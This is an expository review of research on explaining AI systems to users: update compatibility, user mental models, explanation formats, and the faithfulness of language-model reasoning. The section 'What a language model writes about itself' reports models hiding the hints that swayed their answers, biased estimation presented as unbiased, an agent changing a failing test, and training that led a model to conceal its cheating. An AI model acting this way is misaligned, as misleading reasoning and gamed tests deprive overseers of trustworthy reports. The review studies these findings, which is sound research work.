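A mental model can also become false when the machine changes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can make an AI system more accurate but the person using it less accurate. Users learn from experience when to trust a system, and a new version may make mistakes in the cases they have stopped checking.

Bansal and colleagues measured this by what they called compatibility:

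compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose an old diagnostic program is right in 80 of 100 cases and a new one is right in 85, including 72 of the original 80. The compatibility is 72/80, or 0.9. A doctor who has learned which 20 cases the old program gets wrong, and always diagnoses those correctly herself, makes no mistakes when working with it. If she works the same way after the update, she will accept eight wrong diagnoses. The new program gets 13 of her 20 cases right, but this doesn't help because she is still diagnosing them herself.

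In tests on three kinds of high-stakes decision, ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues proposed penalising a new version during training for mistakes the old one did not make. This usually trades some accuracy for compatibility. Another remedy would be telling users where the new version fails, as long as its mistakes follow a pattern people can learn.

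### What people believe about their assistants

Language-model assistants make this problem worse because people use several of them and all of them keep changing. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) looked for false beliefs in records of programmers' conversations and settled on eight types that researchers could identify reliably. It notes that the same person may use one assistant with access to her employer's documents but not the internet, and another that can read the files on her computer. A belief that is true of one can easily be false of the other. The study inferred these beliefs from what people typed, so some users may have known a request would probably fail and tried it anyway.

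Users can misunderstand how an assistant's memory works, for example. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews with users of assistants that store facts about them and retrieve these later. Many thought that an assistant remembered things only within a single conversation. Others thought its memory was part of the data it had learned from, and many said they didn't know. The first belief led some users to start a new conversation when an assistant got stuck on a bad instruction, which may not work if the assistant has stored the instruction.

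People learn from experience, but they need a way to notice a system's mistakes. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used a question-answering game to study how people judged translations of speech. Users who were fluent or intermediate in the original language consistently got better at this, while those with only basic knowledge struggled. People noticed when a translation was incomplete or contained words the program had misheard, but had the most trouble with errors related to the topic.

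The study also found that showing users the program's transcript of the speech helped them form accurate mental models. Highlighting the parts of the translation that were probably wrong encouraged overreliance, perhaps because users assumed everything else was correct. The transcript gave users evidence to judge for themselves, which fits Hoffman and colleagues' advice.

What people learn from a model's mistake also depends on what they already believed. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Amon Rapp and colleagues on nonsensical answers. People with a background in computer science, or a lot of experience with language models, treated these answers as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced them of its own accord, and some became afraid of AI in general.

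### Why false models survive good explanations

One reason is that an explanation can make people feel they understand before they do. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners seem particularly likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. They can follow what happens on the screen and assume they also understand the mechanism, so they have no reason to look for gaps in their understanding.

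People are also good at explaining contradictions away. *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary of research by Johnson-Laird and his colleagues, reports that people who notice an inconsistency spontaneously invent an explanation for it. Once they have a plausible explanation, they are less likely to judge the original statements inconsistent, whether or not the explanation is true. For example, a user might believe that an assistant remembers nothing from earlier conversations. If it mentions her dog in a new conversation, she may decide that it made a lucky guess, since many people have dogs, and so explain away the best evidence against her belief.

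The same research found that people often change their beliefs far more than they need to. This conflicts with model reconciliation's assumption that the user will adopt the correction and leave their other beliefs alone. The nurse who is correctly told that the main corridor is blocked might wrongly conclude that the whole ground floor is closed, or that the robot avoids builders.

Some people hold several mental models at once. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) finds that long-term users of language models alternate between treating the model as a tool and treating it as something like a person. This lets them tolerate evidence that would otherwise make them reconsider how reliable it is. They switch in response to the risks they encounter, so they may have little wish to settle on one view. If users hold their beliefs about the model partly to stay comfortable relying on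 it, correcting a fact about how it works may not change much.

False models also persist because they often work. Starting a new conversation usually helps when an assistant is stuck, since it removes most of the text that misled it. The user has no way of knowing that some stored facts remain, so each success strengthens her belief that a new conversation erases everything.

Explanations that suit what users already believe could make their mental models worse. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. The interviewees looked for things such as details of personal experience, a coherent story and believable emotions. The researchers then had a language model explain a fake-review detector's decisions in those terms. In a comparison with 166 participants, people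 rated these explanations higher than highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction, trust and help with decisions.

People may well find such explanations easier to follow. But the detector may have relied on statistical patterns in the words, which the highlighting was meant to show. If so, an explanation that a review lacks believable emotion is plausible but not faithful, and it confirms the user's false belief that the detector judges reviews as she does. The ratings can't show this, so the researchers would have to ask participants to predict the detector's decisions on new reviews, including some that sound sincere but that it labels fake.

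Cases like these can also help repair a false model, because the user's model and a correct one predict different results. Someone who thinks that new conversations start from nothing could open one and ask the assistant what it knows about her. Seeing her prediction fail gives her a reason to listen to an explanation of how the memory works. Hoffman and colleagues likewise recommend showing learners where a system fails, but warn that people first need to know what it normally does. Otherwise the failures may only frustrate them and make them distrust the system.

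## Which formats do the theories favour, and do they work?

An explanation format can fit a theory without helping anyone, so designers need to know which theories support it and what happened when people used it.

| Format | Theory in its favour | Theory against it | What tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Sensemaking: it gives users data to check against what they know | Contrastive explanation: it includes features that fact and foil share | Mixed effects on decisions, and often more acceptance of wrong outputs |
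| Counterfactual | Causal selection: it can name a cause that the user controls | Contrastive explanation: it changes the case instead of comparing two outputs for the same case | Higher ratings than "because" explanations, but no better predictions of what the system will do |
| Similar example | Sensemaking: comparing cases shows where a category ends | Conversation: the user has to guess which similarity matters | Few direct tests; in one game, real cases taught players less than small invented changes |
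| Rule | Mental models: it covers many cases at once | Causal selection: a full rule includes causes that nobody needs to hear | Few direct tests; simple "because" sentences helped prediction as much as counterfactuals |
| Natural-language rationale | Conversation and reason explanation: it can use the terms in which people explain themselves | Sensemaking: a fluent but false reason supports a wrong frame | High ratings, but false rationales also persuade |
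| Evidence for and against several hypotheses | Data-frame theory: people test one frame against another | Conversation and simplicity: it is more than most people ask for | Less overreliance in one experiment, no better decisions in another |

No format has every theory behind it. An AI agent's trace may combine several of them.

### Four kinds of success

Researchers who report that an explanation worked may mean any of four things:

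- Satisfaction: users like the explanation, find it helpful or trust the system more.
- Understanding: users can predict what the system will do, or identify the inputs that matter.
- Decision accuracy: users make better decisions with the explanation than without it.
- Appropriate reliance: users accept the system's outputs when they are right and reject them when they are wrong. The two ways to fail are overreliance and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct outputs.

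A person can do well on one measure of success and badly on another. Someone who accepts every output of a program that is right 95 per cent of the time makes accurate decisions but never catches a mistake. Someone else may predict the program's outputs perfectly without knowing which of them are wrong.

Satisfaction is the easiest to measure, and some studies measure little else. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added feature attributions and charts to a tool for building machine-learning models without programming. Ten novices and ten experts tried these explanations and gave them a median usefulness rating of 5 out of 5, although the experts were more critical of their completeness. The study can't show whether the explanations helped, because all the participants saw them and none had to use them to make a decision.

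### Highlighted features

Feature attributions may make users more willing to accept an output without making them better at judging it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which people were more likely to accept a recommendation, correct or not, when it came with an explanation. Explanations therefore made people's decisions more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

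Highlighting can also make a good system look bad. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate they had seen it to be. A program that recognises birds by the texture of the background might be right nearly every time, but a faithful heat map would still lead users to underestimate its record so far. They might be right, though, to worry about how it would do on new pictures.

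Attributions can help if designers choose what to show, though Lai and colleagues' selective explanations improved decisions for only one of two sets of film reviews.

### Small changes or realistic ones?

Programs usually find a counterfactual by searching for an input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

loss(h(x′), y′) + C × distance(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, h is the model and y′ is the output the user wanted. The first term is large if x′ doesn't produce that output, and the second is large if x′ is very different from x. C sets how much the second term matters. The result is the closest counterfactual, the smallest change that would have given the user that output.

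The smallest change may be absurd. For example, a 20-year-old might learn that she would have got a loan with 25 years of work experience. Some methods therefore allow only plausible inputs, for example by choosing x′ from real cases in the training data. A counterfactual chosen from real cases is also an explanation by example.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) compared the two kinds in a game about feeding aliens. In each of twelve rounds, players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the number of aliens grew or shrank. After every second round, they saw which choices would have produced a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and another saw plausible ones from the training data. Under the game's hidden rule, one plant made the aliens multiply, but only in combination with the right amount of either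 of two others.

The researchers expected the plausible counterfactuals to teach people more than the closest ones. They recruited 100 players and analysed 74, after removing those who had rushed or not paid attention. The groups performed similarly for most of the game, but by the last two rounds players who saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly more aliens. Despite performing better, these players were no better at naming the plants that mattered, and the two groups gave their explanations similar ratings.

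Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a small change may seem more plausible to people than a realistic but distant one, because it resembles what happened. It is also easier to learn from, since fewer things differ. But people don't know what aliens normally eat, whereas a 20-year-old applicant told to have 25 years of experience would notice at once that something was wrong. The result is therefore a weak reason to give absurd advice in familiar areas.

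### "If" or "because"?

In 2023, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne published four experiments comparing counterfactuals with causal explanations. In the first, 177 people saw 16 decisions by an imaginary app. For some, the app judged whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. For others, it judged whether a chemical was safe to handle, using the same numbers under unfamiliar technical names. Each decision came with an explanation. For example, a man called Elliot was under the limit, and people read either that he would have been over it on an empty stomach or that he was under it because his stomach was full.

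People rated the counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but did not understand the app any better after seeing them. When people predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases, those who had seen causal explanations did just as well. On average, people got 66 per cent right for drinkers and 56 per cent for chemicals, and guessing would have scored 50.

In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases were about themselves and decided whether to drive or to handle the chemical. This time people's decisions matched the app's more often with counterfactuals, but only for cases the app classified as safe. For dangerous ones, causal explanations worked better. Celar and Byrne point out that in both situations the better explanation mentioned the danger, either that Elliot *would have been* over the limit or that somebody else *was* over it. The mention of danger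 may therefore have mattered more than the choice between "if" and "because".

In the last two experiments, the app got every decision wrong. The preference for counterfactuals disappeared, and neither kind of explanation changed how often people agreed with the app. Knowledge of the subject did make a difference. People agreed with the faulty app in about 42 per cent of cases about alcohol, where they could tell that drinking more doesn't make a driver safer, and in about 52 per cent of cases about chemicals, where they had no such knowledge.

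A counterfactual about a program can also teach people something false about the world, a concern raised in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022). Suppose a user learns that a program would have predicted a higher salary for her if she had owned a more expensive car. She might conclude that buying one would raise her salary, when the prediction only reflects the fact that well-paid people own such cars.

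### Reasons that contain no information

In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier for permission to go first. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94 per cent if the researcher gave a real reason (being in a rush), and 93 per cent if the reason was empty ("because I have to make copies").

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same idea on a diet app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw "placebic" ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real explanations of how the app used the mother's details to calculate calories and nutrients, and how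 certain it was.

For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. Participants also rated how far they agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. The median was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. Eight of the ten people who saw placebic explanations felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of the ten who saw real ones.

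With ten people in each group, the study reported only descriptive results, without statistical tests. The placebic text also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, which may have led some people to choose the salad. Still, the study gives good reason to compare real explanations with empty ones. If a new format increases trust compared with no explanation, users may simply have responded to being given a reason.

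Empty explanations don't always work. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. Participants mostly went with their own intuition. Perhaps people with an opinion about a song can recognise a bad argument about it, while users of the diet app had nothing to compare the explanations with.

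Language models can produce false reasons that are much harder to recognise. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. High ratings for a rationale, such as those in Naveed and colleagues' study of fake reviews, are therefore little evidence that it makes users better informed.

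But a rationale also gives users something to disagree with. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people screened innovations with help from a language model. When the AI's advice was to fail an innovation on objective criteria, people who engaged more deeply with the advice, as shown by mouse tracking, overrode it more often, especially if it included a narrative. This is a sign that they scrutinised the advice, although overriding good advice makes decisions worse.

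### Evidence without a recommendation

The formats so far all justify an output that the user has already seen. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argued that decision aids should often not make recommendations at all. He imagined two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster, like most AI decision aids, always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

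A doctor who uses a diagnostic program has to make sense of both the patient's symptoms and the program's output. An ordinary explanation helps her understand the output, but her job is to explain the symptoms. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, shows her the evidence for and against each diagnosis she is considering. He based it on the data-frame theory and argued that leaving out a recommendation would make her less likely to fixate on one diagnosis.

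Miller also criticised contrastive explanations, though he had done much to establish their importance. Designers usually build them to give evidence for the recommendation and against the alternatives, so they persuade the user to accept it. He proposed evaluative AI only for fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about.

Le and colleagues tested the idea by having people judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. They calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported each price, using a measure called the weight of evidence:

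weight = log [P(feature | this price) / P(feature | another price)]

Suppose 60 per cent of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm, the weight, is about 1.1, so good construction is evidence for a high price. If 10 per cent of high-priced houses are very old, compared with 40 per cent of the others, the ratio is 0.25 and the weight is about −1.4. For a house that is both well built and very old, the total is −0.3, which is slight evidence against a high price. Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent.

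In the experiment, 302 people each judged twelve houses, chosen so that the model was wrong about half of them. Participants also stated how likely they thought each price was. The researchers turned these answers into a Brier score, which measures the gap between people's confidence and the truth. A perfect score is 0, and confident mistakes raise the score more than hesitant ones.

| What participants saw | Overreliance | Under-reliance | Brier score |
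|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| The same evidence, but no recommendation | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| Evidence about all three prices, but no recommendation | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

In the two groups without a recommendation, overreliance means choosing the same wrong price as the hidden model. People who saw evidence about all three prices made this mistake much less often than those who saw a recommendation. They also had the best Brier scores and took no longer. The middle group saw evidence without knowing which price it was about. When the researchers asked another 95 people to explain their choices, those shown this kind of evidence often ignored it and relied on what they knew about houses.

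Whether evaluative AI would help depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it is right about 90 houses in 100 and people behave as they did in the experiment. Compared with a recommendation, evaluative AI would lead them to accept about two fewer wrong answers but reject about six more correct ones. By the same calculation, it would reduce the total number of mistakes only if the model were right less than about three quarters of the time. A hospital might still use it with a more accurate model if the program's wrong diagnoses were far more dangerous than doctors' wrong diagnoses.

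The evidence can also be misleading. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and everybody who saw it chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. The evidence weights came from the same model as the prediction, so a mistake in the model affected both.

A later test, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), found no significant improvement in decisions. People engaged little with the evidence for and against each option, and seemed to think in much the same way as people who use conventional AI tools. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI takes more effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller's audience, who liked the idea of Prudence, did not have to make that extra effort.

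### A scorecard for explanations

Instead of comparing formats, Hoffman and colleagues proposed rating explanations by how well they support users' own sensemaking. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) sets out their scorecard, which has seven levels above a system that explains nothing:

1. Features: what the system looked at, as in a heat map.
2. Successes: examples of cases it got right.
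3. Failures: examples of cases it got wrong.
4. Reasoning: the rules by which it decides.
5. Diagnosis of failures: why it got those cases wrong.
6. Exploration: what would change its output, including counterfactuals.
7. Interactive adaptation: the user gives feedback, and both the system and the user's mental model improve.

The order reflects the view that people have to explain a system to themselves. Successes may suggest several ideas about how it works, and failures help users rule some of them out. Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI systems, and found that people needed to know how a system fails as much as how it works. Only about half of the professionals always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had.

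The researchers applied the scorecard to 34 systems from the literature, giving each the highest level it reached. Eleven reached level 6 or 7, but many only highlighted features, and none had diagnosing failures as its highest level. Of the 165 reports the researchers started with, only eleven described experiments with people.

The scorecard is useful as a list of things a designer might add, but less convincing as a measure of quality. It assigns level 6 both to a program that tells a loan applicant how much more income she would have needed and to one that lets users change the details of a traffic scene and watch what a self-driving car would do. Two raters initially agreed on only about half the systems. A high level also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful, and the researchers had yet to test whether higher levels lead to better mental models or more appropriate trust.

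### Do explanations improve joint decisions?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation (−0.23) worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This shortfall came mainly from tasks in which people made decisions, and from cases in which the AI alone was better than the people. Whether the AI explained its outputs made no significant difference.

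This comparison covers many formats and tasks at once, so a good format could be hidden among bad ones. The experiments also predate today's AI systems. But AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so the cases in which a person's involvement lowered accuracy have probably become more common.

Miller reached a similar conclusion in his shorter review. He cited six publications in which explanations had little effect on decisions, and three exceptions. Many participants hardly engaged with the explanations, and some of those who engaged became overconfident. The most effective remedies he discussed, such as making people decide before they see the recommendation, were the ones participants liked least.

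These results may be due to the formats tested. Most experiments used highlighted features or a defence of a single recommendation, which few theories of explanation favour. If so, designs that follow the theories should do better, and some have. People learned more about choosing exercises from Buçinca and colleagues' contrastive explanations, and participants in Le and colleagues' study relied less on a model that was wrong.

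The theories may instead be wrong, or at least a poor guide to design. Those same contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance, chat has shown little advantage over static displays, and Kornowicz's participants made little use of the evidence they saw. Designers' unfamiliarity with the psychology probably doesn't explain all of these results.

But the theories don't all make the same prediction. Research on contrast, causal selection and conversation mostly describes what people ask for and which answers they accept. Celar and Byrne's participants preferred counterfactuals, as this research would suggest. They didn't predict the app any better, but that doesn't contradict the research. The mistake was to assume that an answer people find natural will also improve their decisions. The data-frame theory describes how people reach good judgements, so evaluative AI is a fairer test of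 it, but the two experiments gave conflicting results.

An explanation can make users more accurate than the AI only if it helps them recognise the AI's mistakes, and for that they need knowledge the AI lacks or has failed to use. One of Le and colleagues' participants rejected a recommendation because the house was very old and the AI seemed not to have taken this into account. A heat map, a rule or a counterfactual could have revealed the same omission, but only to someone who knew that the age of a house matters.

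## Do findings about people carry over to machines?

Much of the advice to designers is based on the assumption that machines should explain themselves the way people explain things to each other. Miller thought this a reasonable starting point. The assumption is safest for findings about listeners, because whoever reads a machine's explanation is still a person who can take in only a few causes at a time. It is more doubtful for findings about explainers, because a program, unlike a human colleague, didn't make its decision with a mind much like the listener's.

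### Convincing and true

People learn to explain partly by finding out which explanations satisfy others. If a machine learns the same way, its explanations may become more convincing without becoming more accurate, leaving them plausible but not faithful.

Even tools meant to be faithful can mislead. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares most machine explanations to scientific models. Newton's physics, for example, is good enough for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. LIME and similar tools fit a simple formula to a complicated program's behaviour near one case. Experts who know where the formula stops working can use it to answer many "what if" questions, but laypeople who take it for an account of the whole program may apply it to cases where it is wrong.

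Suppose the loan applicant with 60 penalty points earns £22,000, and 25 of her points are the penalty the program gives everyone who earns less than £30,000. Raising and lowering her income by a few hundred pounds won't change the result, so a tool that tests income this way will give it a score of zero. That score is correct for small changes, but she would have got the loan without those 25 points.

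A single score for each feature also can't show that a feature's importance depends on how much it changes. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example from Miller. An animal with six legs and four wings is probably a bee. If it has three wings, it is probably a bee that has lost one, but if it has two, it may be a fly. A single score for "wings" can't show that one missing wing hardly matters but two matter a lot.

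Scoring a feature requires a comparison, too. To find out how much part of a picture matters, a tool has to replace it with something. If the tool paints it grey, parts that were already grey will seem unimportant. If the tool blurs it, colour will seem unimportant, because blurring removes texture but keeps colour. By choosing the replacement, the designer has in effect chosen a foil, and the user doesn't know what it is.

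Mittelstadt and colleagues preferred what they called contrastive explanations, although their main examples are counterfactual. A counterfactual needs no approximation, because anyone with access to the program can enter the changed data and see the result. The applicant could learn that with an income of £30,000 she would have had 35 points and got the loan. The three had already proposed a method for computing counterfactuals, so they were not neutral. But their argument is a good reply to the worry about plausibility, because an explanation can take a form that people find natural and still be easy to check.

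But a single counterfactual answers only one question, and the applicant may have wanted to know something else, such as whether the bank treated her fairly. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore wanted explanations to be interactive, so that people could ask for the comparison they needed and dispute the decision. A counterfactual also describes only what the program would have done, not how it works. And when several counterfactuals are true, a bank can pick the one least likely to cause trouble.

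### What a language model writes about itself

An explanation from a language model is harder to check because it is more text from the system that needs explaining. For example, in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to add 36 and 59, and traced what happened inside it. One path produced a rough estimate of the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together, the two paths gave the correct answer, 95.

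When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, the reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This explanation is short, clear and familiar, which makes it good by many of the standards that people apply to each other. But it describes the method that schools teach, and the model had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

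The same research found that the model's written reasoning sometimes matched its internal steps, as when it found the square root of 0.64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it described a calculation that the researchers found no evidence it had done. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that led there. However, their method captures only a fraction of what happens in the model, and takes hours of work even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

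A simpler test uses only what the model writes. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early version from 2023, in which researchers arranged the example questions so that the right answer always came first. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the first option, but their reasoning never mentioned the arrangement. When this led them to a wrong answer, they produced detailed arguments for it.

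Since then, developers have introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to write out long reasoning before they answer. Their explanations are generally more faithful. In an early comparison, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), other language models rarely mentioned the cues that had influenced them, while reasoning models did so more often. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A model's faithfulness depended more on its developer and training than on its size.

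In another experiment, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The answers usually changed accordingly, so the reasoning text did affect them, but the models seldom disclosed this influence.

| What influenced the answer | Model | How often the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| A hint in the question | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025 test) | 25% |
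| A hint in the question | DeepSeek-R1 (2025 test) | 39% |
| A hint in the question | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of Young's 12 | 39.7% |
| A hint in the question | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of Young's 12 | 89.9% |
| A plausible planted thought | DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% |
| An extreme planted thought | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |

These figures are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. It also matters which text the user reads. Keywords acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. The hints were planted for the tests, so the percentages don't show how often reasoning text misleads people in ordinary use.

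Reasoning can be unfaithful even when the prompt contains no hint. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to make an estimate that could fall on the "good" or the "bad" side of a threshold. The model often reached a figure on the bad side and then revised its assumptions until the figure fell on the good side. In its full reasoning, the model almost always wrote that it intended to be unbiased. Readers who believed this would have been misled, though they could have noticed the revisions by following the numbers.

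Some reasoning steps may also have no effect on the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed single steps from the reasoning of 16 models. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary for the answer. In o4-mini, a reasoning model, the figure was between 74 and 88 per cent on five of six tasks. An unnecessary step can still be true. For example, a model may decide immediately that a film review is positive and then describe the review quite accurately. But a user who thinks such a step caused the answer has misunderstood it.

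Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning text may help people monitor a model even if it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation. For example, if an agent writes that it will change a failing test to make it pass, the programmer learns something important even if the agent leaves other things out. She learns much less when the reasoning text contains no such statement.

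Training can make that silence even less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, analyses a small training run that penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of its cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

### Do people do any better?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they do things either. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

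Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often rely on common ideas about what causes such behaviour, rather than on observing their own mental processes. Good quality is a sensible reason to choose stockings, so shoppers gave that sort of reason. If Anthropic is right about where the model's account of the sum came from, the two cases are rather alike, because both the shoppers and the model gave explanations that anybody might have given.

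The comparison has limits. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report quite accurately what they are attending to while they solve a problem. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper knows that she carried the 1. People's reports are most likely to be wrong when they have to say afterwards what influenced a choice they made without much thought.

It can be fair to demand more from machines even if human explanations are unreliable. When a lot depends on a decision, people don't rely only on the word of whoever made it. Courts hear witnesses, and regulators ask for trials of a drug even if its inventor can explain why it should work. People also have much less experience with machines' explanations than with each other's excuses. A system can solve graduate-level science questions and then give a wrong account of how it did a sum.

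Machines are also easier to test. Nisbett and Wilson could not make a shopper forget her choice and choose again with the stockings in a different order. A developer can rerun a language model without its earlier answer and with the options reordered as often as she likes, at least for short tasks. So human confabulation is a poor excuse for machines that give unfaithful explanations. It does give us reason to be cautious about using human explanations as a model, since some of them never accurately reported how people decide.

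This matters less for Malle's theory of reason explanations, which leaves open what causes behaviour, but it matters a lot for a designer who trains a machine to give the same kinds of reasons and assumes they will then be true of the machine.

### Which people?

Even findings about listeners may not hold for all listeners. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 user studies of machine explanations from 2012 to 2022. Ninety-nine did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 tested only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which have about 12 per cent of the world's population. Seventy-five of the 107 drew conclusions about people or users in general, and 63 of those 75 had tested only people from these countries.

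Peters and Carman also read 34 reviews of user studies, and 28 said nothing about cultural differences. Peters and Carman's examples of overly broad conclusions include Miller's statement that people rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event, and a claim by Mueller and colleagues that people tend to prefer complex explanations to simple ones if they can compare the two. However, Mueller and colleagues' review was one of only two that mentioned cultural differences relevant to machine explanations.

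There is evidence that people explain behaviour differently across cultures. In several studies, American participants mostly cited internal factors such as beliefs, attitudes or character, while participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China gave more weight to external factors such as social rules and economic circumstances. Asked why a nurse helped a patient, for example, one person may say that she wanted to, and another that it is her job. Some cultures also lack concepts that closely match "belief" and "desire", and in some Pacific societies people are supposed to avoid speculating in public about what others think.

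Other differences are relevant to the format of an explanation. Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of ambiguous situations than Americans did. East Asian participants tended to sort objects by similarity, while Western participants used rules, so the two groups might differ in whether they find similar examples or explicit rules more helpful.

Peters and Carman argue that machine explanations mostly suit the Western pattern. Of the 206 studies, 183 tested explanations that cited factors inside the system, and only seven considered explanations that cited factors such as social rules or context. One learning app, for instance, told students that it "thinks" their level matches an exercise. Peters and Carman suggest telling them instead that the exercise matched the level of most similar users.

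Nobody knows whether students in India would prefer the second version, because none of the 206 studies made such a comparison. Peters and Carman acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that a country is a crude stand-in for a culture and that they read only publications in English. They counted a study's conclusions as too broad if the study made even one unqualified claim about what "users" do, though such a claim may sometimes have been careless wording. A broad conclusion can also be true even if the researchers had no good evidence for it.

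The more general theories can allow for much of this variation. Hilton argued that a good explanation depends on what the listener knows, and Hesslow that the unspoken foil depends on what the listener considers normal, so on both theories we should expect people from different cultures to accept different answers. Lipton supported his Difference Condition with arguments about what makes a cause relevant to a question, not with a survey. Cultural differences are a more serious problem for specific recommendations, such as citing only one or two causes or explaining a robot's actions by its beliefs and desires. These replies leave open whether people everywhere find contrastive explanations equally natural.

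People in the same country can also interpret an explanation differently. A case study in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) suggested that people familiar with the technical side of computing differed from others in how understandable they found explanations and how much confidence the explanations gave them. Ehsan and colleagues examined this further in *The Who in XAI* (2024), where people with and without a background in AI judged simulated robots that explained their actions in different ways, including one that showed only numbers.

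Both groups trusted the numbers too much, but for different reasons. People with a background in AI tended to associate numbers with logical reasoning, even when they couldn't tell what these numbers meant. People without one tended to take numbers they couldn't understand as a sign that the robot was intelligent. So technical knowledge doesn't necessarily protect people from a misleading explanation. If a developer tests an explanation on colleagues and they like it, that may not show whether they understood it or how other users will interpret it.

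These differences are a reason to test explanations on their intended users. Psychology is still useful here, since psychologists and other social scientists discovered most of the differences.

### How people explain, and how they should

Even a universal habit of explaining could be a bad one. Many of Lombrozo's participants preferred an explanation with a single disease to a much more probable one with two, and most of Langer's library users let someone go ahead of them when given an empty reason. A machine that exploited these habits would persuade its users but leave them worse informed.

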